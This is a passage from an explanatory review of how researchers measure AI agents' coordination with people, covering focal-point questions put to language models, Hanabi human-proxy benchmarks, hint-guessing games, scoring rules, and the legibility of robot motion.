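The first row is the hardest test of generalisation, because the programs had trained only on the original grid. The program trained on raw descriptions fell to the level of random guessing. The one trained on the four properties lost only about 5 points, so it had learned something about how people choose that was not tied to one layout.

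These accuracy figures mostly measure how often an answer matched one person's choice. Zuckerman and colleagues compared each answer with that of the person who had played the game, or with the majority answer if the same game had come up more than once. Because the games were random, few people answered any one of them, so nobody can calculate the highest possible accuracy. An accuracy of 34% on the eight-option grid might be close to that maximum or far below it. To find out, researchers would have to give the same set of boards to many people.

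The four properties also leave out culture unless a researcher adds it by hand. When Zuckerman and colleagues gave the second candidate the surname Cohen, one of the most common in Israel, and the others American surnames, the share of students who chose that candidate rose from 16% to 27%. Adding a small bonus for this candidate raised the agent's accuracy by 9%.

### Language models on the same questions

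Language models are trained on a lot of human writing, so they might already be able to predict which options stand out to people. Aharon and colleagues had each model answer all 28 Amsterdam and Nottingham questions with each of the three instructions. They asked each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options.

The main comparison covers seven models with downloadable weights. Five were released in 2024 and belong to Meta's Llama 3 series or Alibaba's Qwen 2 and 2.5 series. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, were released in August 2025. An appendix adds GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the results are therefore for models that newer ones have since surpassed.

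The researchers mainly report the normalised index. When they pooled the answers of all seven models, the models agreed with each other more than people did when picking. The models did worse than people on the Nottingham questions only when guessing or coordinating. Pooling only models from the same family raised the index, because related models tend to give the same answers. According to the paper's text, people still led in Nottingham when guessing and coordinating, but its table gives the large Llama models 2.50 for coordinating, against 2.18 for people.

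The models went wrong on some individual questions. In one, the options were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who guessed or coordinated overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. In another, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, but the models almost always chose whichever option came first. On the question about prizes, the models most often coordinated on chocolate rather than money.

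Some models found patterns that few people would notice. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's answer mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

Aharon and colleagues varied how long models reasoned, which did not help, and also tried three additions to the prompt. One recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, and another listed properties like those that Zuckerman and colleagues used. Neither had much effect overall. The third, the "culture" prompt, told the model that it was in the participants' city and paired with a person from there, and asked it to decide based on what people there would like to do or have. With this prompt, the models' index matched or exceeded that of people in both cities.

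The culture prompt worked as intended on the question about times of the week. Nearly all the answers became "Saturday night", and the coordination index rose to 4.74 out of 5. But the prompt did not help with Florida, and models could overapply it when they reasoned at length. GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year, and chose red from a list of colours because it is the club's colour.

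### Whether the models match people

A rise in the index shows that models agree more with each other, but they may be agreeing on an answer that people don't give. When the prompt recommended choosing an option unlike the others, the models almost always answered "Ontario" to the question about Florida, because Ontario is the only Canadian province in the list. Their index for coordinating was 2.86, almost the same as the human 2.88. But the human figure implies that between 70% and 76% of people chose Florida and fewer than 30% chose Ontario.

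The same prompt raised the models' index on the question about prizes from 2.71 to 3.25. Aharon and colleagues describe this as approaching human performance, but the models favoured "win nothing". At most about 7% of people can have chosen that answer, since about 93% chose money.

A model can also get a high index by always taking the first option. Suppose a question has five options, and each of the three random orders starts with a different one. The model then chooses each of those three options 30 times, which gives a normalised index of 1.63, higher than the human average for picking in either city. But because the orders are random, on average the model matches people no more often than chance.

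Models often coordinate even when the options have no cultural associations. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in repeated games with one another and with fixed strategies. The options had random, abstract labels, and coordination rates were between 0.62 and 0.85. These rates don't measure whether a model would choose the most common human answer, such as Saturday night.

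Aharon and colleagues report a more direct test in their appendix. They compared the index for a sample of 50 human answers with the index for a sample of 50 answers drawn from both people and GPT-oss-120B. If the model chose what people choose, mixing in its answers should not lower the index. The table gives the averages for people and for the larger models of two families, then the change in the human index when GPT-oss-120B's answers were mixed in.

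| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Change with GPT-oss-120B, plain prompt | Change with GPT-oss-120B, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | −0.17 | +0.31 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | −0.68 | −0.45 |
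| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | −0.87 | −0.49 |

With the plain prompt, adding the model lowered the index in five of the six rows, and the drops were largest when people were coordinating. The culture prompt made the drops smaller, but the index still fell for guessing and coordinating in Nottingham.

These changes also give a rough estimate of how often the model and people match. If half of the mixed sample's answers come from each source, a quarter of its pairs are two people, a quarter are two answers from the model, and half are a person and the model. For coordinating in Nottingham with the plain prompt, the mixed index is 2.18 − 0.87, or 1.31. The model's index with itself should be at least about 1, the value for random answers, so the index for person-model pairs is at most about 1.03. GPT-oss-120B therefore matched people about as often as random answers would,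 or less often if its own answers matched each other more than random answers would.

With the culture prompt, the same calculation gives at most 1.8, below the 2.18 that people achieved with each other. If GPT-oss-120B's index with itself was about 2.5, similar to those of the Llama and Qwen models given that prompt, the estimate falls to about 1.0. The samples are small and this is only one model, but the result is far from the human-level coordination that the index among models suggests.

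The positive changes are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model that agrees strongly with itself raises the index of any mixed sample through the pairs that contain only its own answers. Publishing the match rate for each model and question would show whether the changes reflect agreement with people, and researchers can calculate it from the same answers.

### A game with unequal payoffs

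Aharon and colleagues also tested models against recorded human choices in a bargaining game that resembles Mehta and her co-authors' task with circles and squares. Two players each have one square on a nine-by-nine board with several discs scattered on it. Each player assigns every disc to one of the two squares without seeing the other's assignments. If they agree on a disc, the owner of the chosen square gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

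The human choices came from an earlier experiment with 93 university students. The table shows the average total payoffs over ten boards when a person, a simple rule or a GPT-oss model was paired with recorded human choices.

| Player | Its own payoff | Payoff of the recorded human side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 | 60.6 |
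| Gives each disc to the nearer square | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

The choices come from real people, so this directly tests whether a model's choices fit theirs. GPT-oss-120B coordinated with them better than another person did. But giving each disc to the nearer square worked even better, so the result does not require a subtle understanding of people. Longer reasoning did not raise the payoffs.

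The game also shows that when payoffs are unequal, a player's own payoff is a poor measure of coordination. The player that claims every disc coordinates worst but earns the most for itself, because some people give way. Its payoff reflects selfishness as well as coordination, much as a Hanabi score reflects skill as well as coordination. The joint total is more informative here, because every disagreement lowers it and every agreement adds the same amount, whoever gets the disc.

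### Whether the partner is a person or a program

The people in these experiments were trying to match other people. The website visitors tried to choose the pile that most other players would choose, and the students choosing candidates believed their partners were in other classes. An agent that learns their most common choice will coordinate with someone who treats it like a person.

But people may expect a machine to choose differently from a person, as with the automated booking line. Someone who believes that programs take the first item in a list might choose Colorado if it came first, even though they would choose Florida when playing with a friend. An agent that learned to answer "Florida" would then fail to match them.

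The language models faced the opposite problem, because the plain prompts for guessing and coordinating told them that their partner was another language model. A common explanation in their output for choosing the first option was that another model would probably choose it too. That reasoning fits the instruction but works poorly with a human partner, so some of the models' apparent ignorance of human focal points may come from the prompt. The culture prompt both changed the partner to a person and asked for cultural reasoning, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Researchers could separate the two by changing only the partner.

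## Agreement with human moves in longer games

In a one-shot game, researchers can put the same question to many people and count the answers. In Hanabi, the best move depends on the cards and both players' earlier moves, including hints, and two people rarely face the same situation. Researchers therefore use records of games between people. They show the agent what one player saw on each turn and compare its choice with the move that player made.

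The recorded game then continues with the human move, whatever the agent chose. If the person played a card that the agent would have discarded, the agent next sees the game as it stood after the card was played. All agents face the same situations, so none benefits from an easier deck or a better partner. However, no agent has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

### Accuracy and cross-entropy loss

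Accuracy is the share of situations in which the agent's preferred move is the one the person made. Like the match rate in one-shot games, its ceiling is below 100%, because people don't all make the same move in the same situation. In longer games, nobody can calculate this ceiling, since the records usually contain only one person's move for each situation.

Accuracy also ignores near misses. An agent gets no credit for ranking the human move a close second, even when both moves are sensible. Cross-entropy loss takes this into account by using the probability p that the agent gave to the human move:

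loss = −(1/N) × sum over the N human moves of ln p

The penalty for a human move is 0 if the agent gave that move a probability of 100%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 1.61 if it gave 20%. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches 0%.

Suppose two agents have the same favourite move in every situation, and people make that move 70% of the time. The hesitant agent gives its favourite a probability of 60%, and when the person makes a different move, it has given that move 20%. For the confident agent, these probabilities are 99.99% and 0.001%. The loss on each disagreement is 1.61 for the hesitant agent and 11.5 for the confident one. Their average losses are 0.84 and 3.45, although their accuracy is identical. The confident agent would have to agree with people about 93% of the time to match the hesitant agent's average loss.

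The loss therefore partly measures calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration matters in a program that forecasts human moves, but much less in a partner, because if both agents always play their favourite move, they play identically and no person could tell them apart. Training for a high score also does little to keep an agent's probabilities spread across several moves, because if one move is worth slightly more than another, the agent does best by always choosing it.

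Researchers can reduce this effect by mixing some random guessing into every agent's probabilities before calculating the loss. Two-player Hanabi has 20 possible moves, so spreading a tenth of the probability evenly over them gives each move at least 0.5% and limits any penalty to 5.3. The confident agent's loss falls to 1.66 and the hesitant agent's rises to 0.93. Reporting accuracy next to the loss is simpler and shows much the same thing.

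### Guessing from people's hints

Ma and colleagues tested agreement in a game they call hint-guess, which is only two moves long. Each player has five cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Both players can see both hands. The hinter also knows which of the guesser's cards is the target, and shows the guesser one card from the hinter's own hand. The guesser then picks one of their own cards, and both players score 1 if its number and letter match the target's. Hints have no set meaning, so the guesser has to work out why the hinter chose that card.

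Ten university students each gave hints in 15 random games, for 150 games in all. Each then guessed in 15 games using another student's hints. The hinters never saw the guesses and the guessers never learned the targets, so nobody could pick up a partner's habits. The researchers then gave the same hints to two kinds of agent, neither trained on human data. One kind matches cards by similarity, and the other is a baseline with a simpler neural network, whose separate training runs develop private codes.

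Human pairs scored 0.75 on average, and people paired with the similarity agent scored 0.77. The difference is about three games in 150, which is too small to show that either did better. The baseline did little better than random guessing, which scores 0.28. The similarity agent chose the same card as the human guesser in 80.7% of games, and the baseline did so in 40.7%.

The similarity agent and the human guesser agreed in 121 games, but the human guessers were right in at most 113, so the agent and the person made the same wrong guess in at least eight. These shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct guesses that they read hints in the same way, because two good guessers will often agree simply by finding the target, and the rules don't reward shared mistakes.

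The similarity agent also scored substantially higher with hinters who led their human guesser to the target more often, while the baseline's scores rose less. The hinters' success rates with human guessers ranged from below 50% to above 90%. Ma and colleagues describe this as a difference in skill, but it could also be a difference in compatibility, because a hinter who follows an unusual rule will do badly with other people however carefully they apply it. Only one student guessed from each hinter's cards, so the hinter's success also depended on that student.

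The results show that the agent understands people's hints. It only guessed in this experiment, so researchers would have to let it give hints to human guessers to find out whether people understand them. The hinters were also told to assume that the guesser was an ordinary person, so the results don't show what hints they would have given a machine.

Ma and colleagues also compared the similarity agents with agents that match cards by dissimilarity. They used four small scenarios, each with a hint they considered natural for people. In one, the hinter holds 1B and 3C, the guesser holds 1B and 2A, and the target is 2A. Neither of the hinter's cards resembles the target, but the hinter would have shown 1B to mean 1B, so 3C must mean 2A. The table shows how often each kind of agent gave the natural hint and how often the guesser found the target, when both players were the same kind of agent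 but came from separate training runs.

| Scenario | Similarity: natural hint | Similarity: wins | Dissimilarity: natural hint | Dissimilarity: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinter holds a copy of the target | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Hinter's card shares one feature with the target | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Guesser must rule out the other card | 100% | 100% | 9.3% | 92.2% |
| Shared features and ruling out combined | 97.9% | 99.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

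The dissimilarity agents almost never give the natural hint, yet they nearly always win because their partners also expect the opposite card. In random games with five cards each, separately trained dissimilarity agents score 0.71 together, compared with 0.77 for similarity agents, so cross-play scores barely distinguish the two kinds. However, the researchers judged for themselves which hints were natural, and they didn't test the dissimilarity agents with people.

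Off-belief learning scored no better than chance in hint-guess, even when its agents played with copies of themselves. The method trains agents to ignore hidden conventions in a partner's moves, and hints in this game carry information only through such conventions. It does much better in Hanabi, where every hint reveals a true fact about the cards.

### Building stand-ins for human players

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Dizdarević and colleagues set up in 2025, measures agents in two ways. An agent plays Hanabi with proxies for human players, and it can also predict the moves in recorded human games. The researchers built the proxies from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. They released 3,079 of the games for training other agents and kept the proxies and the remaining games private so that nobody could tailor an agent to the test.

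The first step was behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to predict a person's next move from everything that player has seen so far. The clones predicted moves well but played unreliably. Playing with copies of themselves, the two clones lost all three lives in 11% and 18% of two-player games, and in 76% and 66% of three-player games. One bad move can take a clone into a situation that people rarely reach, where it has few examples to follow.

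To make the clones sturdier, the researchers trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. The training minimises

(1 − λ) × reinforcement-learning loss + λ × D

where D measures how far the proxy's move probabilities have moved from the original clone's. With λ at 0, the proxy only tries to score well. A larger λ keeps it closer to the clone.

The researchers tested several values of λ, starting each time from the same two-player clone. The table shows how well the resulting agents predicted human moves in games held back from training, and how 5,000 self-play games ended.

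| λ | Accuracy | Loss | Perfect scores | Games scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 7.39 | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 1.37 | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 0.73 | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 0.55 | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 0.47 | 1,166 | 113 |

The original clone had an accuracy of 67.4% and a loss of 0.47. With λ at 0 or 0.01, the agents scored much better than the clone in self-play but coordinated poorly with it because they had developed their own conventions. With larger values of λ, they played well both with the clone and with one another. Among agents that differ only in λ, then, those that agree more with human moves are also more compatible with human-like partners. Between the first two rows, the loss falls by four-fifths while accuracy rises by only about 11 percentage points, which shows the effect of confidence.

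The final two-player proxies used λ values of 0.3 and 0.2. In self-play, they averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points, 3 to 4 more than their clones, and scored 0 in at most one game in a thousand. On the held-back games, they matched 63% of human moves, slightly fewer than the clones' 67%. The human move was among a proxy's two most likely moves 82% of the time and among its four most likely 95% of the time.

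Dizdarević and colleagues also compared the proxies' general habits with those in the human games. People gave a hint on 47% of turns when they could, and the two-player proxies on 45% and 48%. The proxies also had about as much information as people did about the cards they played. These averages would reveal a proxy that hints far too often, but two players can hint equally often and mean completely different things by their hints.

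One proxy game, checked move by move, is more informative about conventions. The researchers judged every move against the H-Group conventions, the written system that hanab.live's regular players use, and found that 88% complied. They described most of the failures as confusions between conventions, the kind of mistake a person might make. In one case, the proxy tried to protect a 2 from being discarded but pointed out two identical cards, which the conventions discourage.

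In all these tests, the researchers compared the proxies with recorded games, written rules or clones. They call play with real people the "ultimate validation" and leave it to future work.

### The challenge leaderboard

Each agent plays 1,000 games with the proxies for each number of players, under the scoring rule that gives 0 to a team that loses all its lives. Participants must register an evaluation in advance and can run it only once. The researchers tested seven methods on both parts of the two-player challenge:

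- Off-belief learning (level 4) and other-play use no human data.
- Plain self-play also uses no human data.
- Population training teaches an agent to play well with 36 self-play agents, each saved at four stages of training.
- Imitation is a clone trained on the released games.
- Regularised imitation adds self-play with a penalty for drifting, as in the proxies, but also starts from the released games.
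- The best response to imitation trains with an imitation clone as its partner and learns to score as highly as possible with it.

| Method | Mean score | Median score | Loss | Rank by mean score | Rank by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Best response to imitation | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 2 | 6 |
| Population training | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 3 | 4 |
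| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 4 | 5 |
| Regularised imitation | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 5 | 2 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6 | 7 |
| Imitation | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 7 | 1 |

In the paper's table, off-belief learning scores 1.6 points higher than the best response to imitation, but one sentence in the paper ranks the best response to imitation first. The challenge team's blog, AH2AC2, gives the same figures as the table. These are the challenge's initial results from 2025, and new entries appear on its website as participants finish their games.

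The two measures rank the methods very differently. Rank correlation expresses the difference as a single number. It is 1 if two measures put the agents in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if the orders have little to do with each other. When there are no ties, a common version is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Reading down the table, the squared differences are 4, 16, 1, 1, 9, 1 and 36, which add up to 68. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 68) / (7 × 48), or about −0.21.

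Seven methods are too few to show that better prediction goes with worse scores. Leaving out only imitation changes the correlation to about +0.26. With three players, the correlation across the six methods that have both figures is −0.14. But the loss can't substitute for the score, because the method with the best loss had the worst score in both versions of the game.

The imitation agent comes last because its mistakes have consequences in play that the prediction test does not measure. Each player makes about 33 moves in a two-player game. An agent that copied people perfectly on 90% of its moves and lost a life on each of the rest would lose about three lives per game, enough to turn many otherwise good games into a score of 0. The imitation agent matches people on only 46% of moves. Many of its other moves may be harmless, but its median score of 0 means that it lost at least half its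 games.

The best response to imitation, by contrast, matches 25% of human moves, five times as many as guessing evenly among the 20 moves would, but its loss is more than three times the 3.0 that such guessing would produce. Its extreme confidence explains the high loss but not the whole difference from imitation, because its accuracy is also lower. This agent learned which moves work well with a human-like partner, and those aren't necessarily the moves a person would make in its place.

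A version trained with a clone of the full private dataset shows more clearly that an agent can fit its partner's conventions almost perfectly and still predict human moves poorly. It scored 22.59 with the proxies, almost the same as the 22.76 that the proxies scored with one another, but its loss in predicting human moves was 5.00, compared with 0.54 for the proxies.

Off-belief learning is the only method near the top on both measures. It learns the value of each move rather than the probability that a person would make it, so its loss depends on how researchers turn those values into probabilities. Even so, its score shows that an agent can coordinate well with these proxies without seeing any human games.

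Other-play's median score of 19 is close to the leaders', but its mean is only 13.91. It seems to coordinate well in many games and lose all its lives in others. Ranking by median would move it from fourth place to third.

The challenge also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 that many newer ones have since surpassed. With two players, it averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when the prompt explained the H-Group conventions, with a median of 0 in both cases. With three players and the same explanation, it averaged 14.62, the highest score of any method under the challenge's limits. The challenge ran only 100 games with DeepSeek-R1 and did not include it in the prediction test, nor did it test off-belief learning with three players.

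The three-player losses are harder to interpret than the two-player ones. One three-player proxy has a reported loss of 0.63, but its reported accuracies imply a loss of at least 0.66 since, for example, it cannot have given more than a one-in-seven chance to any move outside its six most likely. The researchers must have averaged the loss and the accuracies over different sets of moves. It is therefore safer to compare losses only between agents tested with the same number of players.

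### Whose conventions the proxies follow

The challenge measures agreement with a particular group of players. All the games used to build the proxies come from people who follow the H-Group conventions, although players combine these differently and some know them better than others. The blogger vEnhance described learning the conventions as "learning a new game". Someone who knows only the rules of Hanabi may interpret the same hints quite differently.

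The site also changes the game. vEnhance explains that hanab.live tracks what each player knows about their cards and lets them look back at earlier hints. The records therefore contain few of the memory lapses that are common when people play with real cards, and a proxy trained on these records has little chance to learn how people recover from forgetting.

The records also over-represent successful games, so an agent that agrees with the challenge's recorded moves is agreeing with people whose game went well. Like the released sample, the full two-player data behind the proxies contain no lost games, and their average score is 23.09. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, analysed 425 other two-player games from the same site without selecting them by score, and those averaged 18.52.

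Even a proxy for experienced players may reproduce common conventions and miss rarer ones. One rarer convention is the finesse, in which one player hints at a card and the partner responds by playing a different card, whose position in the hand the convention specifies. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which, immediately after a colour hint about one card, someone played another card that no hint had pointed to. Judged by the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Off-belief learning agents rarely make such plays, even at level 5, the highest level tested.

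Those level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points with copies of themselves, well above the average in the 425 human games, but they had failed to learn one of the site's best-known tricks. A high score therefore does not show that an agent has learned all the human conventions.

Average accuracy can hide the same gap. Plays that immediately follow a hint about another card make up about 4% of plays in the 425 games and 2% in the challenge's released two-player games. An agent could get all of them wrong and lose very little accuracy. Researchers would need to report agreement separately for different kinds of situation to detect this.

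Clones probably have this weakness too. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of human play kept the conventions that people share with off-belief learning agents but lost the ones found only in human games. The challenge's proxies had more data and further training, so they may have kept more. Still, the conventions that Dizdarević and colleagues identified in their annotated game do not include a finesse. If the proxies don't use finesses, an agent gains nothing on the leaderboard by understanding them.

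The opposite problem arises when an agent expects conventions that its partner doesn't use. Fukushima and Puphal paired a level-5 agent with a level-1 agent, which treats hints almost entirely as literal facts. When the level-5 agent played a card immediately after its partner named the card's colour, the play failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when its partner was a copy of itself. The pair averaged 19.33 points, while two level-1 agents averaged 21.09. An agent trained to agree with hanab.live's regular players could misread a beginner's colour hints in the same way.

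## Asking people to predict the agent's moves and read its intentions

Recorded human games can't show what people expect of an agent, so researchers have to ask. They pause the game before the agent's turn, ask the person what the agent will do, and then score the answer against the agent's move. This reverses the prediction test in the Hanabi challenge, where agents predict people's moves.

### Choosing what to ask

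The questions should be ones people have enough information to answer. In Hanabi, players can't see their own cards. They can predict that the agent will play its second card, but they can't know whether it will hint "green", since that depends on whether they hold a green card. Researchers can ask players whether the agent will play, discard or hint, and which of its own cards it will use. To test whether people can predict exact hints, researchers need observers who can see both hands.

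Observers can watch recorded games, so many people can answer the same question about the same position without disturbing the game. But they have less reason than a player to study the agent, because their score doesn't depend on it.

In live play, people see the agent's next move after predicting it, so they keep learning about the agent during the test. With recorded games, researchers can hide that move and test what people have learned so far without teaching them more.

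### Scoring the answers

Accuracy treats a lucky guess and a confident prediction alike, so researchers can also ask for probabilities. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that the agent will play a card, 30% that it will discard and 10% that it will hint. One way to score this answer is

Brier score = sum over options k of (p(k) − o(k))²

Here p(k) is the probability the person gave to option k, and o(k) is 1 for the move the agent made and 0 for the others. If the agent plays a card, the score is (0.6 − 1)² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. The logarithmic score, whose average over many moves is the cross-entropy loss, is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Lower is better for both scores. If the agent discards instead, the scores rise to 0.86 and 1.20.

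Both are proper scoring rules, which means that people can expect their best average score if they report what they believe. In the example, an honest answer has an expected Brier score of 0.54. Claiming to be certain that the agent will play scores 0 if right and 2 if wrong, for a worse expected score of 0.80. A rule that scored people by the probability they gave to the actual move would reward exaggeration, because honest answers would average 0.46 and false certainty 0.60.

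The Brier score is usually safer than the logarithmic score with volunteers. People readily assign zero probability to something, and if it then happens, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

Researchers also need to correct for chance. If an agent hints on half its turns, someone who always answers "hint" is right 50% of the time without knowing anything else about it. A common correction is

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

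With a baseline of 50%, an accuracy of 60% becomes a score of 0.2. The baseline should account for forced moves, since an agent with no information tokens left can't give a hint.

Obvious moves are a bigger problem because they can hide differences between agents. Suppose 60 of 100 moves are so obvious that people predict 95% of them whichever agent is playing. On the other 40, people predict half of agent A's moves and a quarter of agent B's. Overall accuracy is then 77% for A and 67% for B, a gap of only 10 percentage points, even though people predict A's less obvious moves twice as often as B's.

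Researchers can avoid this by asking only about positions where several competent agents would make different moves. They can also compare people's predictions for A with B's moves in the same positions. If the predictions fit B equally well, people have predicted what any sensible player would do and have shown no particular knowledge of A.

### Before and after people see the agent play

The heads-or-tails agents show how people's predictions change as they rely less on their prior expectations and more on what they have observed. Suppose that before the first round, people give each agent a 70% chance of playing heads (another invented figure), and that they hold this belief as firmly as if they had already watched two rounds. After watching an agent play heads in all of n rounds, they give heads a probability of (1.4 + n) / (2 + n). The table shows the average probability they give to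 each agent's actual next move.

| Agent | Before round 1 | After 3 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 70% | 88% | 94% |
| Always tails | 30% | 72% | 86% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first point of each curve shows how well the agent matches people's prior expectations. People hold the same belief about all three agents at this stage, so the differences come entirely from what the agents do. The slope shows how quickly people learn. Researchers should report the two separately, because an average over all rounds could hide the difference between an agent whose moves people expected from the start and one they got used to.

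The slope depends partly on how much room predictions have to improve. Over three rounds, the probability rises by 42 points for the tails agent but only 18 for the heads agent, where it started higher. Both agents are equally regular, and in each case people close 60% of the initial gap to 100%. That share is a fairer measure of learning than the raw gain. For the coin-tosser there is no gap to close, since nobody can do better than 50%.

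Researchers can collect the first data point only once from each person, and it depends on how the researchers describe the agent. People may expect different moves from "a computer program" than from "a program trained on human games".

### Predicting a program that answers questions about pictures

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, measured both kinds of expectation by asking online workers to predict either whether a program would answer a question about a picture correctly or exactly what it would answer. The program, which newer systems have long since surpassed, chose from 1,000 possible answers and scored 62% on a standard test, compared with 83% for people.

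At first the workers knew only that the program was an AI trained to answer questions about images. They predicted its successes and failures with 59.9% accuracy, slightly below the 61.5% they would have scored by always predicting success. If successes and failures count equally, the workers scored 54.2%, compared with 50% for always predicting success, which never identifies a failure.

They were also too optimistic, predicting success 75% of the time. They often expected the program to get counting questions right, although programs of this kind were bad at counting. A different group predicted the program's exact answers and was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 15.8% for always guessing "yes", the program's most common answer.

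To measure learning, the researchers gave each new participant one question, such as "What time is it?", with 100 different pictures. Some participants got feedback after each of the first 50 predictions, while others got none. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

| What people predicted | Always giving the most common result | People without feedback | People with feedback |
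|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer would be correct | 58.3% | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| The exact answer | 31.4% | 21.3% | 51.1% |

The people without feedback also saw all 100 pictures, so practice alone doesn't explain the difference. For exact answers, the baseline in the table is the program's most common answer to each question. Newcomers had no way of knowing that answer, so their low score is a fair measure of what they expected beforehand. People with feedback did much better than the baseline. Only 28 people took part across these four conditions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

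Some of what people learned was simple. The program often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and it answered "What time is it?" with words such as "daytime" instead of a clock time. Like the tails agent, it had habits that people didn't expect but could learn. But each person learned about a single question repeated 100 times, while a partner in Hanabi or Overcooked faces far more varied situations.

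Another version of the experiment shows why the test should resemble the task. Some people trained by guessing the one answer the program had given to a whole group of pictures. They were right 68.7% of the time during training, compared with 49.3% for people who trained on single pictures. But when everyone was tested on single pictures, the people who had trained on groups scored 41.6%, compared with 51.1% for the others.

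The researchers also tried to help people by showing them the program's confidence, or maps of the parts of the picture that most influenced its answer. Neither significantly improved people's predictions beyond the gains from feedback.

### From goal to action and from action to goal

Predicting an agent's move is different from inferring its intention from the move. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) formalised this difference for robots that move near people. A movement is predictable if it is the one people expect when they already know the robot's goal, such as which object it is about to pick up. It is legible if people who don't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement.

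Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use handwriting to illustrate the difference between legibility and predictability. People write more clearly when others have to read the text, but nobody expects them to write that way in a diary, so clear handwriting in a diary would be legible but not predictable.

Researchers can test both properties with hints in Hanabi. To test predictability, they can tell people which card the agent is trying to get its partner to play, and ask which hint it will give. To test legibility, they can show people the hint and ask what the agent is trying to get its partner to do.

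The two can conflict. Suppose an agent hints at a card either to get it played or to stop its partner from discarding it, and people consider these aims equally likely. The first two rows of the table give invented figures for how strongly people expect each hint under each aim. The last row follows from Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of each aim proportional to how strongly people would expect the hint if the agent had that aim.

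| | Rank hint | Colour hint |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if the aim is to get the card played | 60% | 40% |
| Expected if the aim is to save the card | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that people read the hint as "play" | 40% | 80% |

If the agent wants the card played, people are more likely to predict a rank hint, but they are twice as likely to understand a colour hint. The partner has to act on the hint, so the less predictable colour hint is better for the team here.

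Experience can remove this conflict if the agent always uses colour hints for "play" and rank hints for "save". People can then learn both to predict the hint and to understand it. But if the agent gives a rank hint for both aims, people soon predict the hint perfectly and still can't tell what it means. This agent would get a perfect score on a test that only asked people to predict its next hint.

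Measuring legibility also requires a correct answer to compare people's readings with. Researchers know the target in the robot experiments and in Ma and colleagues' hint-guess game, but a Hanabi agent trained by reinforcement learning may contain no explicit statement of what a hint is for. Researchers can instead check how a copy of the agent responds to the hint. If the copy usually plays the card, people who read the hint as "play" have understood the convention the agent learned in training.

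### How far an agent can exaggerate

Dragan and Srinivasa model both properties with a cost, such as the length of a robot's path. People expect efficient movement, so the most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost. For legibility, the model uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement so far) is proportional to P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

A movement is less probable under a given goal if it makes reaching that goal less efficient. A robot can therefore make its target clearer by bending its path away from the other objects, even though this makes the path longer.

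A simplified calculation shows the effect. A robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two objects that are equally likely targets. We assume that the probability of a movement under each goal is proportional to e^(−d), where d is how much the movement so far lengthens the best route to that object.

| Start of the path | Extra cost for right object | Extra cost for left object | Chance of "right" with two possible goals | Chance of "right" if people may suspect something else |
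|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 0.4 | 60% | 58% |
| Slightly bent | 0.5 | 2 | 82% | 77% |
| Wide loop | 5 | 8 | 95% | 12% |

With only two possible goals, the wide loop is the most legible path, because it is an unlikely way to reach the right object but an even less likely way to reach the left one. The last column adds a third possibility, that the robot is doing something people hadn't thought of, with a fixed weight of 0.05. Adding it hardly changes the results for the first two paths, but it becomes the best explanation for the loop.

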